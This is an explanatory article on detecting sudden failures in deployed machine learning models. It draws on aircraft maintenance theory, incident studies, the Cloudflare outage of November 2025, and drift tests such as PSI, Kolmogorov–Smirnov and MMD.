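# Monitoring deployed machine learning models for sudden failures

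## What condition monitoring is and why sudden failures are hard for it

A machine learning model is a program that derives its rules from past examples. For instance, a model trained on payments that a bank knows were honest or fraudulent can score a new payment for the risk of fraud. A model is deployed once it is in use on live cases. Deployed models can become less accurate, so the organisations that run them routinely check the input data, the predictions and, where they can measure it, the accuracy.

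These checks closely resemble condition monitoring, which engineers use to look after pumps, turbines and aircraft. Condition monitoring works only if some time passes between the first sign of trouble and the breakdown, and in a sudden failure there may be no such time. This requirement is easy to overlook in software.

### Early signs in machines

A maintenance crew monitors a machine's condition by measuring a property such as vibration or temperature while the machine is in service, and comparing the reading with earlier readings or a fixed limit. A significant change points to a developing fault, which the crew can repair at a convenient time before the machine breaks down. Instruments can detect wear in a bearing weeks or even months before a breakdown.

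The theory behind such checks comes largely from aviation. Nowlan and Heap set it out in *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (1978), which United Airlines produced for the US defence department. Reliability-centred maintenance is a method for choosing maintenance tasks by the consequences of each possible failure. It depends on distinguishing functional failures from potential failures. An item has a functional failure when it can no longer meet the performance standard its operator has specified. A potential failure is an identifiable physical condition from which a functional failure will soon follow. On certain jet engines, for example, turbine blades work loose in their mountings well before they separate. The engine still runs normally, so the pilots have no reason to suspect a problem. A mechanic can find a loose blade by turning the turbine slowly and feeling the blades with a probe,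 and the airline can then remove the engine before anything breaks.

The P-F interval is the time between the first detectable sign of a failure (P) and the loss of function (F). The maintenance consultant Sandy Dunn, in *Introduction to the PF interval*, credits the term to John Moubray, who developed a later version of the method. Dunn gives the example of a rolling bearing. Vibration rises first, followed by unusual noise, then heat, and smoke appears only shortly before the bearing seizes. The same fault therefore has a long P-F interval for a crew with a vibration sensor and a very short one for a crew that waits for smoke. A better instrument moves P earlier, but not to before the fault exists.

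Checks have to be less than one P-F interval apart, or equipment could show its first sign of failure and break down between two of them. The US Department of Defense manual *Reliability-Centered Maintenance* (2024) gives the example of a brake pad with 1/16 inch of material left. If braking power would decline 40,000 miles after that point, an inspection every 10,000 miles will find the thin pad in time.

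The crew also needs time to act. Suppose the sign appears just after a check. A full checking interval I then passes before anyone finds it, and only the P-F interval minus I remains for the response. If the response takes time R, the schedule must satisfy

I ≤ (P-F interval) − R.

Where R is longer than the P-F interval, no schedule satisfies this, and Dunn concludes that the crew needs another technique.

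Checks can also miss what is there. A common rule of thumb is to inspect at half the P-F interval, but in an article on Reliabilityweb, a trade site, Gary West argues that this can be too seldom where a failure could kill someone. He uses a formula from the US Naval Air Systems Command. If one check finds an existing sign with probability θ, then n checks in a row all miss it with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this equal to the largest acceptable probability of a miss, P_acc, gives

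n = ln(P_acc) / ln(1 − θ),

and the crew divides the P-F interval by n. West's case is a structure on 12 hidden bolts with a P-F interval of two years, an inspector who spots a loosening bolt nine times in ten, and an acceptable probability of 1 in 100,000. The formula gives five checks, one every 0.4 years.

The multiplication in that formula is valid only if the misses are independent. An inspector who always looks at the wrong side of the structure will miss the bolt in all five inspections. This matters more for software than for bolts, because an automatic check repeats exactly the same test. If the test can't detect a fault, the check will miss it however often it runs.

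### Failures that give no warning

In Nowlan and Heap's model, every item has some resistance to failure, which use wears down, and it fails when the fluctuating stress on it exceeds the resistance that remains. A tyre fits this model well because its resistance is its tread, which anyone can measure. But one of their diagrams shows an item whose resistance stays constant until a single peak of stress exceeds it. They note that the fan blades of a jet engine can withstand thousands of hours of normal running but may not survive a collision with one goose. An inspection the evening before would have correctly found the blades healthy.

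A condition check makes sense only if a crew can detect reduced resistance to a specific kind of failure, define the warning condition in terms of an explicit task, and count on a reasonably consistent interval between that condition and the failure. Some failures give too little warning for this, and one caused by a goose strike gives none.

Their best-known statistic doesn't measure how common such failures are. Of the aircraft items that United studied, 89 percent had no identifiable age at which they began to wear out, so replacing them at a fixed age would not have made them more reliable. An item with no wear-out age can still give warning by cracking or running hot for some time before it fails, and a condition check can catch it then.

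Maintenance also has to find some failures that have already happened. An aircraft's fire-detection system, for example, can stop working without the crew noticing until there is a fire. Nowlan and Heap call this a hidden function, and the remedy is a scheduled test to check whether the system has already failed. The useful measure here is availability, the chance that the system works when someone needs it. Suppose a device fails on average once in 2,000 hours and is tested every 500 hours. On the usual exponential assumption, its chance of surviving from one test to the next is 0.78, so its average availability is about (1.00 + 0.78) / 2 = 0.89. For roughly 11 percent of the time, the protection is missing and nobody knows. Testing more often reduces that share, and Nowlan and Heap say that such tests always work if the interval is short enough, provided the test can detect the fault.

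Monitoring cannot predict a sudden failure that gives no early sign. It can only detect the failure afterwards, so its success is measured by the detection delay, which is the time, or the number of predictions, from the start of the failure to the first alarm. If a check runs at interval I and never misses, and the failure starts at a random moment, the average delay is I/2. If each check independently catches the failure with probability θ, the average delay is I(1/θ − 1/2). A daily check with a 50% chance of catching the failure therefore takes a day and a half on average. Making the check more sensitive shortens the delay but causes more false alarms.

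### From machines to models

Suppose a payment-fraud model scores 10,000 payments a day and gets 5 percent of them wrong, about 500. One of its inputs is the amount in euros. One morning an upstream system starts sending the amount in cents, so a payment of €25 arrives as 2,500. The model now uses amounts that are a hundred times too large, but the field still holds a positive number, the scores are still in the usual range, and no program reports an error.

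The model's data contain nothing unusual up to the last payment in euros. The first payment in cents is both the first sign of the fault and the first payment it can affect, so the P-F interval is zero. The upstream team may well have announced the change, which would have been some warning, but a monitor that reads only the model's inputs and outputs would have missed it.

Practitioners use the terms for such changes loosely, but the differences between the changes affect what a check can find. In the table below, X is the model's inputs and Y is the true outcome, here whether a payment was fraudulent. P(X) is the distribution of the inputs, and P(Y\|X) is the distribution of outcomes for given inputs.

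| Term | Meaning | Example in the fraud model |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | Any change over time in the data a model meets, gradual or sudden, harmful or not | Payments grow larger every December |
| Input shift | A change in P(X) | More customers start to pay by phone late at night |
| Concept drift | A change in P(Y\|X) | Thieves switch to small grocery purchases, which used to be safe |
| Harmful shift | A change that raises the error above a stated tolerance | The bank tolerates 7 percent errors and the rate reaches 9 |
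| Silent failure | A failure in which valid-looking outputs continue and no error appears | Every payment receives a plausible low score, fraud included |
| Label delay | The time between a prediction and the arrival of the true outcome | A cardholder disputes a payment a month later |

Drift is the broadest of these terms, and much of it is harmless. A model may be as accurate on late-night phone payments as on any others. Whether a shift counts as harmful depends on the tolerance, which someone has to choose. Nowlan and Heap faced the same problem with engines. A high rate of oil consumption may pose no difficulty on a short flight but would empty the tank on a long one. They wanted each organisation to define the boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory in advance and in unmistakable terms, which is also good advice for error rates.

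The switch to cents is hard to classify under these definitions because it is both input shift and concept drift. The distribution of the amount field changes, and so does the meaning of each value. An entry of 2,500 used to carry the fraud risk of a €2,500 payment and now carries that of a €25 payment, although no customer or thief has changed their behaviour. Aircraft crews face a similar problem when they shut down an engine because of erratic readings and a mechanic later finds the fault in the cockpit instruments. In both cases, the changed readings are good evidence that something has happened, but they don't reliably identify the cause.

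It is also a silent failure, the software counterpart of the hidden function. Comparing the scores with the true outcomes would expose it directly, but label delay prevents a prompt comparison because the bank learns of many frauds only when cardholders complain.

### Sudden changes and large changes

An abrupt failure is a loss of any size in a model's usefulness that sets in within one monitoring interval. Abruptness therefore depends partly on how often a team checks the model. A fault that builds up over six hours is abrupt for a team that checks once a day and gradual for a team that checks every half hour. More frequent checks can give a team usable warning of some failures that would otherwise be abrupt. They cannot give warning of the switch to cents, which is complete with the first payment, but they can still shorten the detection delay.

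A sudden failure can also be too small to stand out in the overall error rate. Suppose a fault hits servers that handle 2 percent of the payments, and the error rate for customers on those servers quadruples at once, from 5 to 20 percent. The overall rate rises only to 5.3 percent, or 530 errors a day instead of 500. If errors occur independently, the daily count has a standard deviation of about 22 (√(10,000 × 0.05 × 0.95)), so an extra 30 would hardly stand out, even if the bank knew every true outcome by midnight.

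Suppose fraud tactics change slowly and the error rate climbs by 0.1 percentage points a week. The increase each week is only about ten errors a day, well within the noise, but after a year the rate has passed 10 percent. This failure is far larger overall than the server fault, but condition monitoring is much better suited to it. The rate takes 20 weeks to reach a tolerance of 7 percent, and a trend line would show the climb long before that. Even if labels arrived a month late, there would be time to retrain the model.

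The switch to cents could be both sudden and large. The damage depends on how heavily the model relies on the amount, but suppose the error rate doubles to 10 percent. That is 500 extra errors a day against a standard deviation of 22, so one day's true outcomes would be enough to reveal the change. But with a label delay of 30 days, a bank that relied on outcomes alone would score 300,000 payments and make about 15,000 extra errors before it received the first outcomes from after the switch. A daily check on the amounts themselves would limit the extra errors to about 250 on average, if it caught the change at the first attempt.

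## How a deployed model can break suddenly, and where each break shows

A check on the payment amounts can catch the switch to cents, but a fault elsewhere in the system could leave the amounts unchanged. Before choosing its checks, a team therefore needs to list the ways its model can break and the measurements each break would change.

A break can show in four kinds of measurement: error codes, inputs, outputs and delayed accuracy. Error codes are the messages a program sends when it cannot do its job. On the web they are numbers, and any code from 500 to 599, written 5xx, means that the server failed. Inputs are the data that reach the model, and outputs are the scores or answers that leave it. Delayed accuracy is how well those outputs match the true outcomes, which arrive later, after a wait that depends on the product. Lecture notes for a Stanford course, *Data distribution shifts and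 monitoring* (2022), put the typical window for disputing a card payment at one to three months, whereas someone who wants to watch a recommended TikTok video clicks on it within seconds.

### Faults in the incoming data

A changed format can be harder to spot than a changed unit, because the values may look the same instead of jumping. Robust Intelligence's *Failure modes when productionizing AI systems* describes a test in which one of a model's inputs arrived as the text "123" instead of the number 123. The prediction stayed the same with the software library scikit-learn but changed with LightGBM, XGBoost, TensorFlow and PyTorch. The company sold software for testing models, so it had a reason to publicise such faults, but any team can repeat the test on its own model.

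Features can also go missing. Suppose the fraud model uses the number of payments a card has made in the past hour, and the service that counts them goes down. If the model's program stops when a field is empty, the bank gets an error message. But many programs fill the gap with a default value, often zero, and the model then scores every card as if nobody had used it in the past hour. Counting the zeros would reveal the fault at once. The introduction to the O'Reilly book *Reliable Machine Learning* calls missing or wrongly processed subsets of data a common cause of failure in the pipelines that train models.

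A frozen feature is harder to find. The counting service still responds to requests, but it has stopped updating, so each card keeps last night's count. Every value is plausible, and the counts have the same distribution today as yesterday, so comparing the two days doesn't reveal the fault. The bank could find it by recording when each value was last updated, though few people would think of that as a property of the data.

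According to the Stanford notes, much of what looks like drift on a monitoring screen comes from internal errors, such as pipeline bugs or badly filled missing values, rather than from changes in customers. When an input jumps overnight, it therefore makes sense to look for a bug before retraining the model.

### The wrong model or the wrong server

A model can be wrong even when its inputs are correct. A team may release an older version by accident. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes a worse case at Microsoft, in which an invalid model reached a live service. The deployment raised an error, but a bug in the code discarded it, and the invalid model stayed in place and answered requests.

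Loading the wrong model is easier to notice when it differs greatly from the intended one. A corrupt model may produce obvious nonsense. Last month's fraud model would give almost every payment nearly the same score as this month's, differing mainly on the new kinds of fraud that the bank had retrained the model to catch. Neither the inputs nor the outputs would change noticeably, but a program that compared the version number on each server with the intended one would find the mistake in seconds.

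Large services also have to send each request to the right server. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes unbalanced routing at Microsoft that produced an error code for too many requests. Misrouting is much harder to notice when a request reaches a working server set up for a different job, because the server returns an answer and no error. This happened to some requests for Anthropic's Claude models in 2025. If only a small share of requests is misrouted, the totals for the whole service hardly change, so the team has to look at slices. A slice is a defined part of the traffic that a team monitors separately, such as one pool of servers or one group of users.

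### Numerical and hardware faults

*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) defines silent data corruption as a symptom of hardware faults in which a processor produces incorrect results without any indication from the hardware. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) disputes a common assumption among designers of large systems that a hardware error will stop the program at once. It reports that defective chips that passed the manufacturer's tests turn up in data centres at least ten times as often as published industry targets would allow.

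Meta (2025) puts the rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, whereas engineers had reduced random bit flips from effects such as cosmic rays to about one per million. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) shows how such a fault spreads. A defective processor sometimes calculated the size of a file as 0 when the file had contents. Every program correctly handled the number it received, so the decompression program skipped those files and the database that relied on them was missing data.

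Some numerical faults in a model are much easier to detect than others. A fault may produce a NaN ("not a number", the marker for an undefined result such as zero divided by zero). A NaN spreads through the later calculations that use it, and Meta warns that a single faulty chip can halt a whole training cluster this way. In a live model, a simple test on the output would find a NaN but miss a wrong number in the normal range.

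*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) reports an experiment on how the second kind affects a language model. The researchers took 43 medical exam questions that an 8-billion-parameter model had answered correctly and reran them, flipping single bits in one of the model's internal calculations. Flips in the lowest 24 bits, which change a number relatively little, had no effect. Flips in the top eight bits changed the text in 84.9 percent of trials but the chosen answer in only 5.8 percent (5 of 86). The model gives the answer letter early, before the damage builds up, so a team that scored only the letters would miss most of the changes. Some of the altered text may have been harmless rewording, since the researchers counted any difference from the original. But a defective chip can repeat its error, so the experiment, which flipped one bit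 at a time, may understate the damage.

Alarms inside the calculation catch large corruptions more often than small ones. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested these alarms on two small language models during training. They caught 43 and 41 percent of the faults that altered 10 numbers, and 86 and 78 percent of those that altered 100,000, with one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. These are good results for training, where the system can repeat a suspicious step before using the result, but a live service has less time because a user is waiting for the answer.

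The alternative is to test the chips directly. Meta runs one set of tests during maintenance, which takes 45 to 60 days to cover all its machines. The average detection delay is therefore at least half that interval, or 22 to 30 days. It is longer in practice because the tests miss some faults, which may appear only with certain data, temperatures or voltages. Meta also runs very short tests alongside normal work. According to Meta (2022), within 15 days the short tests found 70 percent of the corruptions that the maintenance tests could take about six months to find. Only the maintenance tests could find the other 30 percent.

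Slicing errors by chip can help here too. Suppose a service uses 2,000 chips, each of which handles 500 requests a day with an error rate of 5 percent. At Meta's rate, two of the chips are faulty. If each faulty chip gets 15 percent of its answers wrong, the two add 100 errors to a daily total of about 50,000. Nobody would notice, because the standard deviation of that total is 218. But the count on each faulty chip rises from 25 to 75, and the standard deviation for a single chip is only about 5. If the team had recorded which chip produced each answer, it would find both faulty chips as soon as it had the true outcomes.

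### Changes in the world

A model can fail overnight even when every part of the system works as intended, because the world has changed. The Stanford notes give the example of a web search for Wuhan. In 2019 the person searching probably wanted travel information, but after the outbreak of COVID-19 they probably wanted to read about where the disease began. This is concept drift, because the best result for the same query changed. The number of such searches presumably rose as well, which would have shifted the distribution of inputs.

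Other sudden changes appear mainly in the inputs. When a celebrity mentions a product, for example, many new users arrive, and the model may or may not serve them well. Thieves who switch to small grocery purchases are harder for the bank to detect, because they want their payments to look ordinary. If there are few such payments, neither the amounts nor the scores change visibly.

### Which signals move

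The table sets each failure against the four signals. "Only signal" marks the failures that typically move delayed accuracy and nothing else.

| Failure | Error codes | Inputs | Outputs | Delayed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit changes upstream | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Number arrives as text | Sometimes | Yes, if a check covers data types | Sometimes | Yes |
| Missing feature, gap filled with a default | No | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
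| Frozen feature with plausible old values | No | No | Rarely | Only signal |
| Corrupt or invalid model file | Sometimes | No | Usually | Yes |
| Older model that still works | No | No | Rarely | Only signal |
| Small share of requests sent to the wrong working server | No | No | Only in that slice | Only signal in the overall figures |
| Overload or crash | Yes | No | Answers missing or late | Little change for the answers that arrive |
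| Numerical fault that produces NaNs | Sometimes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hardware fault that produces plausible numbers | No | No | Rarely | Only signal |
| New kinds of users or cases | No | Yes | Usually | Sometimes |
| Same cases, different outcomes | No | No | No | Only signal |

The entries describe typical cases, and a bad enough fault of almost any kind will eventually shift the model's outputs. Most of the marked failures would be easier to find if the bank also recorded the age of each feature, the version of each model, the server that handled each request, or the result of a test on each chip. No internal record would reveal a new tactic among thieves, because nothing inside the bank has broken.

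### What the outage records count

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020), the best-known count of such failures, draws on almost 15 years of experience to review the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine learning pipelines. It considers whether each cause was specific to machine learning, and whether it came from spreading the work over many machines. Most causes were not specific to machine learning (60 of 96, according to the Stanford notes).

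Mary McGlohon, a Google engineer, reports the same review slightly differently in *Demystifying ML in Production* (2021). She describes 30 percent of causes as "inherent to ML" and 40 percent as "inherent to distributed systems". The other 36 of the 96 failures are 37.5 percent of the total, so the figures don't quite match, perhaps because some causes fitted neither description. The typical causes she lists are familiar to software engineers, such as badly validated releases, overload and unexpected interactions between systems.

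This is encouraging for anyone who already has good software monitoring, but the review could include only outages that someone had noticed. Underwood (2021) remarks in *ML Outage Fable* that many incidents are first discovered in public because model quality is so hard to monitor.

Chen and colleagues studied incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Among the high-severity incidents they examined in depth, 49.8 percent were mainly a loss of performance and 35.7 percent were failed deployments. In the remaining 14.5 percent, the service returned an invalid output without reporting an error. Most of these incidents involved poor-quality answers, and the rest involved faults in the filters that block harmful content. One cause of incidents in the study was worn-out graphics chips that produced gibberish.

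People, rather than monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7 percent for Microsoft's other cloud services. Monitors can miss bad output, which helps to explain the difference. For example, one monitor in the study raises an alarm if more than 4 percent of calls fail within an hour, but it counts a call that returns gibberish as a success. The failure rate would stay at zero even if every answer were gibberish.

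The monitors also raised more false alarms, 11.0 percent against 3.8 percent. A team could lower the threshold to miss fewer incidents, but that would raise still more false alarms, so better monitoring here requires new measurements. Part of the gap may close as the services mature, since nearly half were still in development or preview and many used monitors adapted from other products.

Ranganathan and colleagues study 156 high-severity incidents in Microsoft's language-model serving from a later period, April to June 2025. About 60 percent were failures of the inference engine, the software that runs the model, most often timeouts. Automatic checks found about 74 percent of the incidents before a customer reported them. A wrong configuration caused invalid outputs in only about five incidents, or 3 percent.

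That 3 percent is a poor estimate of how often models fail silently. The study's breakdown by error code covers all 156 incidents, so each one produced an error somewhere. In one case, a speech model produced malformed output under load, and the program reading it failed. A well-formed wrong answer would not have caused that error. Both Microsoft counts also leave out failures that nobody noticed, so they probably understate the silent ones.

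### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites. Its Bot Management product includes a machine learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a program rather than a person, and customers can use the score to block bots. The model needs a feature file that lists the traits it uses. A database query rebuilds this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sends it to its whole network so that the model can keep up with new bots.

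According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC, which made a second set of tables visible. The query selected columns by table name without specifying a database, so it now returned duplicates. Cloudflare says this more than doubled the rows in the file but doesn't give an exact figure. The software normally used about 60 features and had a limit of 200, so the number must have more than tripled to pass the limit.

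At the time, Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of its proxy, the program that passes requests between visitors and websites. In the new version, the oversized file caused an error that the code didn't handle, so the program crashed and visitors received 5xx error pages. The old version returned no errors but wrongly gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots by score would have turned away many real people, while those who didn't use the score saw no effect.

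The outage also quietly made Cloudflare's email security product less accurate at detecting spam, because the product temporarily lost a source of information about the reputation of internet addresses. Cloudflare observed no critical harm to customers.

The main text of Cloudflare's account dates the start of the failures to 11:20, but its timeline lists the first errors in customer traffic at 11:28. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, so detection took either 11 minutes or 3. ThousandEyes' *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (2025), which uses measurements from outside Cloudflare's network, puts the start of the errors at about 11:30.

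Finding the cause took much longer. Engineers began to investigate at 11:32 but were not confident that the feature file was to blame until 13:37. They first pursued slow responses from a storage service that depended on the proxy. The errors also came and went, because engineers were updating the database in stages and the query produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. The whole network could recover for five minutes and then fail again. Internal errors rarely behave like this, so the team suspected an attack. Cloudflare's public status page, which runs on another company's systems, coincidentally went down at the same time.

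A monitor could also have missed the failures because they alternated with successes. ThousandEyes describes how the same test might succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. A check that ran every ten minutes could have passed at both 11:35 and 11:45.

At 13:05 the team reduced the damage by reverting the storage service and a login service to an earlier version of the proxy. The earlier version had the same fault, but its effect was smaller and less visible, so the change was sensible for services that mainly needed requests to get through. The team stopped producing new feature files at 14:24 and had an older, correct file in place across the network by 14:30, when the main impact ended. The remaining services recovered by 17:06.

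If every customer had still been on the old proxy, no surge of 5xx errors would have set off an alarm. A monitor on the outputs could easily have found the fault, since every score was zero, but Cloudflare mentions no such alarm in its account. A check on the file could have caught the fault before any server loaded it. Google runs automatic checks on the data that enter its models, as ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* describes, and a simple limit on the number of rows would have been enough here. Cloudflare has since said it will treat the configuration files it generates as cautiously as files from its users.

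## Comparing batches of incoming data with a reference

The row limit that could have stopped Cloudflare's oversized file is a hard check, a fixed rule that a record or file either meets or breaks. Hard checks need no statistics, and a program can apply them before the data reach the model. Some faults break no fixed rule, and a team can find them only by comparing a whole batch of new data with reference data, which is past data the team considers normal. These comparisons need more data than hard checks do, and their results are less certain.

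### Hard checks

| Check | Example for the fraud model | Sudden failure it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | The amount is a number | The amount arrives as text | A number in the wrong unit |
| Range | The amount is between 0.01 and 10,000 | A change of unit, within a few payments | Wrong values inside the range |
| Missing values | At most 1 percent of payment counts are empty | The counting service goes down | Gaps that another program has already filled with zeros |
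| Allowed values | The country code is on a list | A supplier changes its codes | A valid code in the wrong place |
| Row count | The daily file has 8,000 to 12,000 rows | Half the file is missing | The right number of wrong rows |

A range check could catch the switch from euros to cents within minutes. Suppose the bank accepts no payment above €10,000, so the check flags any amount above 10,000. If 5 percent of payments are above €100, the check would flag all of those after the switch, because each would arrive as a number above 10,000. The first one would come after 20 payments on average, which takes about three minutes at 10,000 payments a day. But if a cautious engineer had set the limit at 1,000,000, the check would miss the switch, because even the largest payment the bank accepts would arrive as 1,000,000, which is not above the limit.

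The check for missing values has to run before any program fills them in. Once a program has replaced them with zeros, every record is valid, and the only sign of the fault is that zeros are far more common than they were last week.

### The population stability index

Banks usually measure such changes with the population stability index (PSI), which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, describe as something of an industry standard. The team divides the reference data into bins, often ten that each hold a tenth of the data, and works out what share of the new batch falls into each bin. It then adds up over all bins

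PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p / q),

where q is a bin's share of the reference data and p is its share of the new batch. No term can be negative, because p − q and ln(p / q) always have the same sign. If all the shares match, PSI is zero.

Suppose one bin of payment amounts grows from 10 to 15 percent of payments and another shrinks from 10 to 5 percent. These changes add 0.020 and 0.035 to PSI, for a total of about 0.055. The switch to cents has a much larger effect because it pushes almost every payment into the top bin. If 91 percent of payments land there and 1 percent in each of the other nine bins, PSI is 3.65.

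The usual rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 as a small change, and anything higher as a substantial one. The cut-offs vary, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2. Ba (2026) points out in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* that the 0.1 and 0.25 thresholds have no statistical justification, because the error rates they produce depend on the number of bins and the amount of data.

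PSI becomes infinite when a bin is empty in one data set but not in the other. This happens whenever a new category appears, but a hard check on allowed values would handle that case better. Teams whose data has many sparse bins can use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. It compares each distribution with the average of the two, so it stays finite even when a bin is empty in one of them.

The formula also works for row counts. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses a version of PSI to check that a system for online experiments splits users evenly among its groups. A bank could use the same method to check that each of its servers still handles its normal share of payments.

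### Small batches and large batches

Even when nothing has changed, a batch never matches the reference data exactly, and small batches match less well than large ones. The size of this effect follows from the formula. When p is close to q, ln(p / q) is roughly (p − q) / q, so for a batch of n records

n × PSI ≈ Σ (np − nq)² / (nq).

The right-hand side is the chi-square statistic, which compares the observed count in each bin with the expected count. If the reference is very large and the distribution hasn't changed, the statistic for ten bins roughly follows a chi-square distribution with nine degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins because the shares must add up to 1.

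This distribution has a mean of 9, so PSI averages 9/n when the data have not changed. At n = 100, a PSI above 0.1 means a statistic above 10, which occurs by chance about 35 percent of the time. At n = 200, the statistic must exceed 20, which happens by chance about 2 percent of the time.

| Records in batch | Average PSI with no change | Chance of passing 0.1 with no change | Threshold that gives 5 percent false alarms |
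|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.169 |
| 200 | 0.045 | 2% | 0.085 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | Almost none | 0.017 |
| 10,000 | 0.0009 | Almost none | 0.0017 |

A small reference also adds noise. With n records in the batch and N in the reference, the correct multiplier is nN / (n + N) instead of n. If both hold 200 records, the multiplier is 100, and the chance of exceeding 0.1 is back at 35 percent. Ba simulated a test that ignored the reference's noise, using five bins and two samples of equal size. It was designed for 5 percent false alarms but produced about 32 percent.

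For the chi-square approximation to be reliable, Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, recommend at least 400 records in each sample and at least five expected records in every bin. A bank with 10,000 payments a day would need just under an hour to collect 400, so detection would take at least that long. Smaller batches also miss more changes. In the paper's credit risk simulations, PSI detected a change only 32 percent of the time with 200 records in each sample.

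A team with smaller batches can use simulation instead of the approximation, as du Pisanie and colleagues describe. A program draws thousands of random batches from the reference distribution, calculates PSI for each, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5 percent of them exceed. This method works for almost any measure of change.

With large batches, the 0.1 rule can instead miss real failures. Suppose the switch to cents affects only the servers that handle 2 percent of payments. The top bin grows from 10 to 11.6 percent of all payments and the others shrink to about 9.8 percent each, so PSI is only 0.003. With 10,000 payments, n × PSI is about 27, well above the 5 percent threshold of 16.9, so a properly calibrated test would very probably raise an alarm. But it would also raise one for many equally small changes that do no harm.

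As a compromise, Du Pisanie and colleagues describe setting a tolerance for the largest relative change in any bin. Here the top bin has grown by 16 percent. Random variation in a bin of 1,000 payments has a standard deviation of 3 percent, so a tolerance of 12 percent would catch the fault on about nine days in ten and almost never produce an alarm by chance. Payments vary more than that on weekends and paydays, so a real bank would have to look at its own history before choosing a tolerance. Monitoring the servers as separate slices would work even better, because the affected slice has a PSI of 3.65 even though it receives only 200 payments a day.

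### Tests without bins

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every possible value, it compares the share of records at or below that value in the two data sets. Its statistic is the largest difference between these shares. If 70 percent of past payments were €50 or less and 1 percent of the new entries are 50 or less, the statistic is at least 0.69. *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) lists the KS test among the methods in Evidently, a popular monitoring library.

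The KS test has the same difficulty with large batches. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe two samples of 100,000 customers in which the share of men rises from 50 to 50.5 percent, a change few bankers would care about. The test rejects the hypothesis of no change with a p-value of 0.15 percent, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large only 15 times in 10,000.

A model with many inputs needs many such tests, which raises the chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one is 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which prevents most false alarms but makes each test less sensitive. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It ranks the p-values of K tests from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 5 percent divided by K, and raises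 an alarm for that input and every input ranked before it.

Ba compared corrections for testing many inputs at once in a simulation with 20 inputs, five of which had changed. Without any correction, 26 percent of the alarms were false. The Bonferroni correction removed nearly all the false alarms, but the tests then detected only 61 percent of the changed inputs. With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, they detected 91 percent, and about 5 percent of the alarms were false. Repeating the tests every day adds false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) examines this effect over 30 daily batches.

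Separate tests can also miss a change in how inputs combine. Large payments might move from the afternoon to the middle of the night while small ones move the other way, leaving both the amounts and the times with the same distributions as before. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect this because it compares whole records. It starts from a kernel, a function that gives each pair of records a similarity score, and calculates

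MMD² = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

If the incoming batch and the reference come from the same distribution, records are as similar across the two sets as within them, and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero. To estimate how large MMD could be by chance, the program shuffles all the records into two random groups, recalculates MMD, and repeats this hundreds of times. Computing time grows with the square of the number of records, so teams usually run the exact version on a few thousand records at most.

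A team can also test the model's outputs instead of its inputs. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but a model that sorts photographs into ten classes produces only ten probabilities per photograph, and the team can run a KS test on each class's probabilities. Jourdan's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Addressing Concept Drift in Machine Learning-Based Monitoring of Manufacturing Processes*, argues for output tests where the model allows them. It found that 34 of 58 published studies tested the inputs and 18 tested the model's confidence in its predictions. Input tests cause more false alarms because they respond to any change, including changes in inputs that the model hardly uses. The reference for an output test should be data that the model did not train on, since a model's confidence can differ on its training examples.

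### What *Failing Loudly* found

In *Failing Loudly*, the best-known comparison of these methods, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They altered the test images in ten ways and left the reference images unchanged. Some alterations added noise or rotated, moved and enlarged the images. Others removed examples of one class or made tiny adversarial changes that mislead a classifier. The alterations affected 10, 50 or 100 percent of the test images, and the statistical tests used between 10 and 10,000 of these images at a 5 percent significance level.

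| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD after an untrained network compresses the images | 20% | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| A classifier trained to tell new images from old | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The table shows the share of shifts that each method detected. KS tests on the classifier's output probabilities did best overall. This was surprising because the theory behind them covers only changes in how common each class is, and most of the simulated shifts altered the images themselves. The tests are also convenient, since any team with a classifier already has the probabilities.

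These averages combine very different cases. The winning method detected 54 percent of large shifts from only 20 images and 82 percent from 100, so a few dozen inputs can be enough to reveal a sudden, severe fault that affects all traffic. But it detected the weakest noise only 10 percent of the time, even with 10,000 images. It also missed more shifts that affected only some of the data. With 1,000 images, it caught 84 percent of shifts that affected every image but 54 percent of those that affected one in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that methods for spotting single unusual inputs may work better for these partial shifts.

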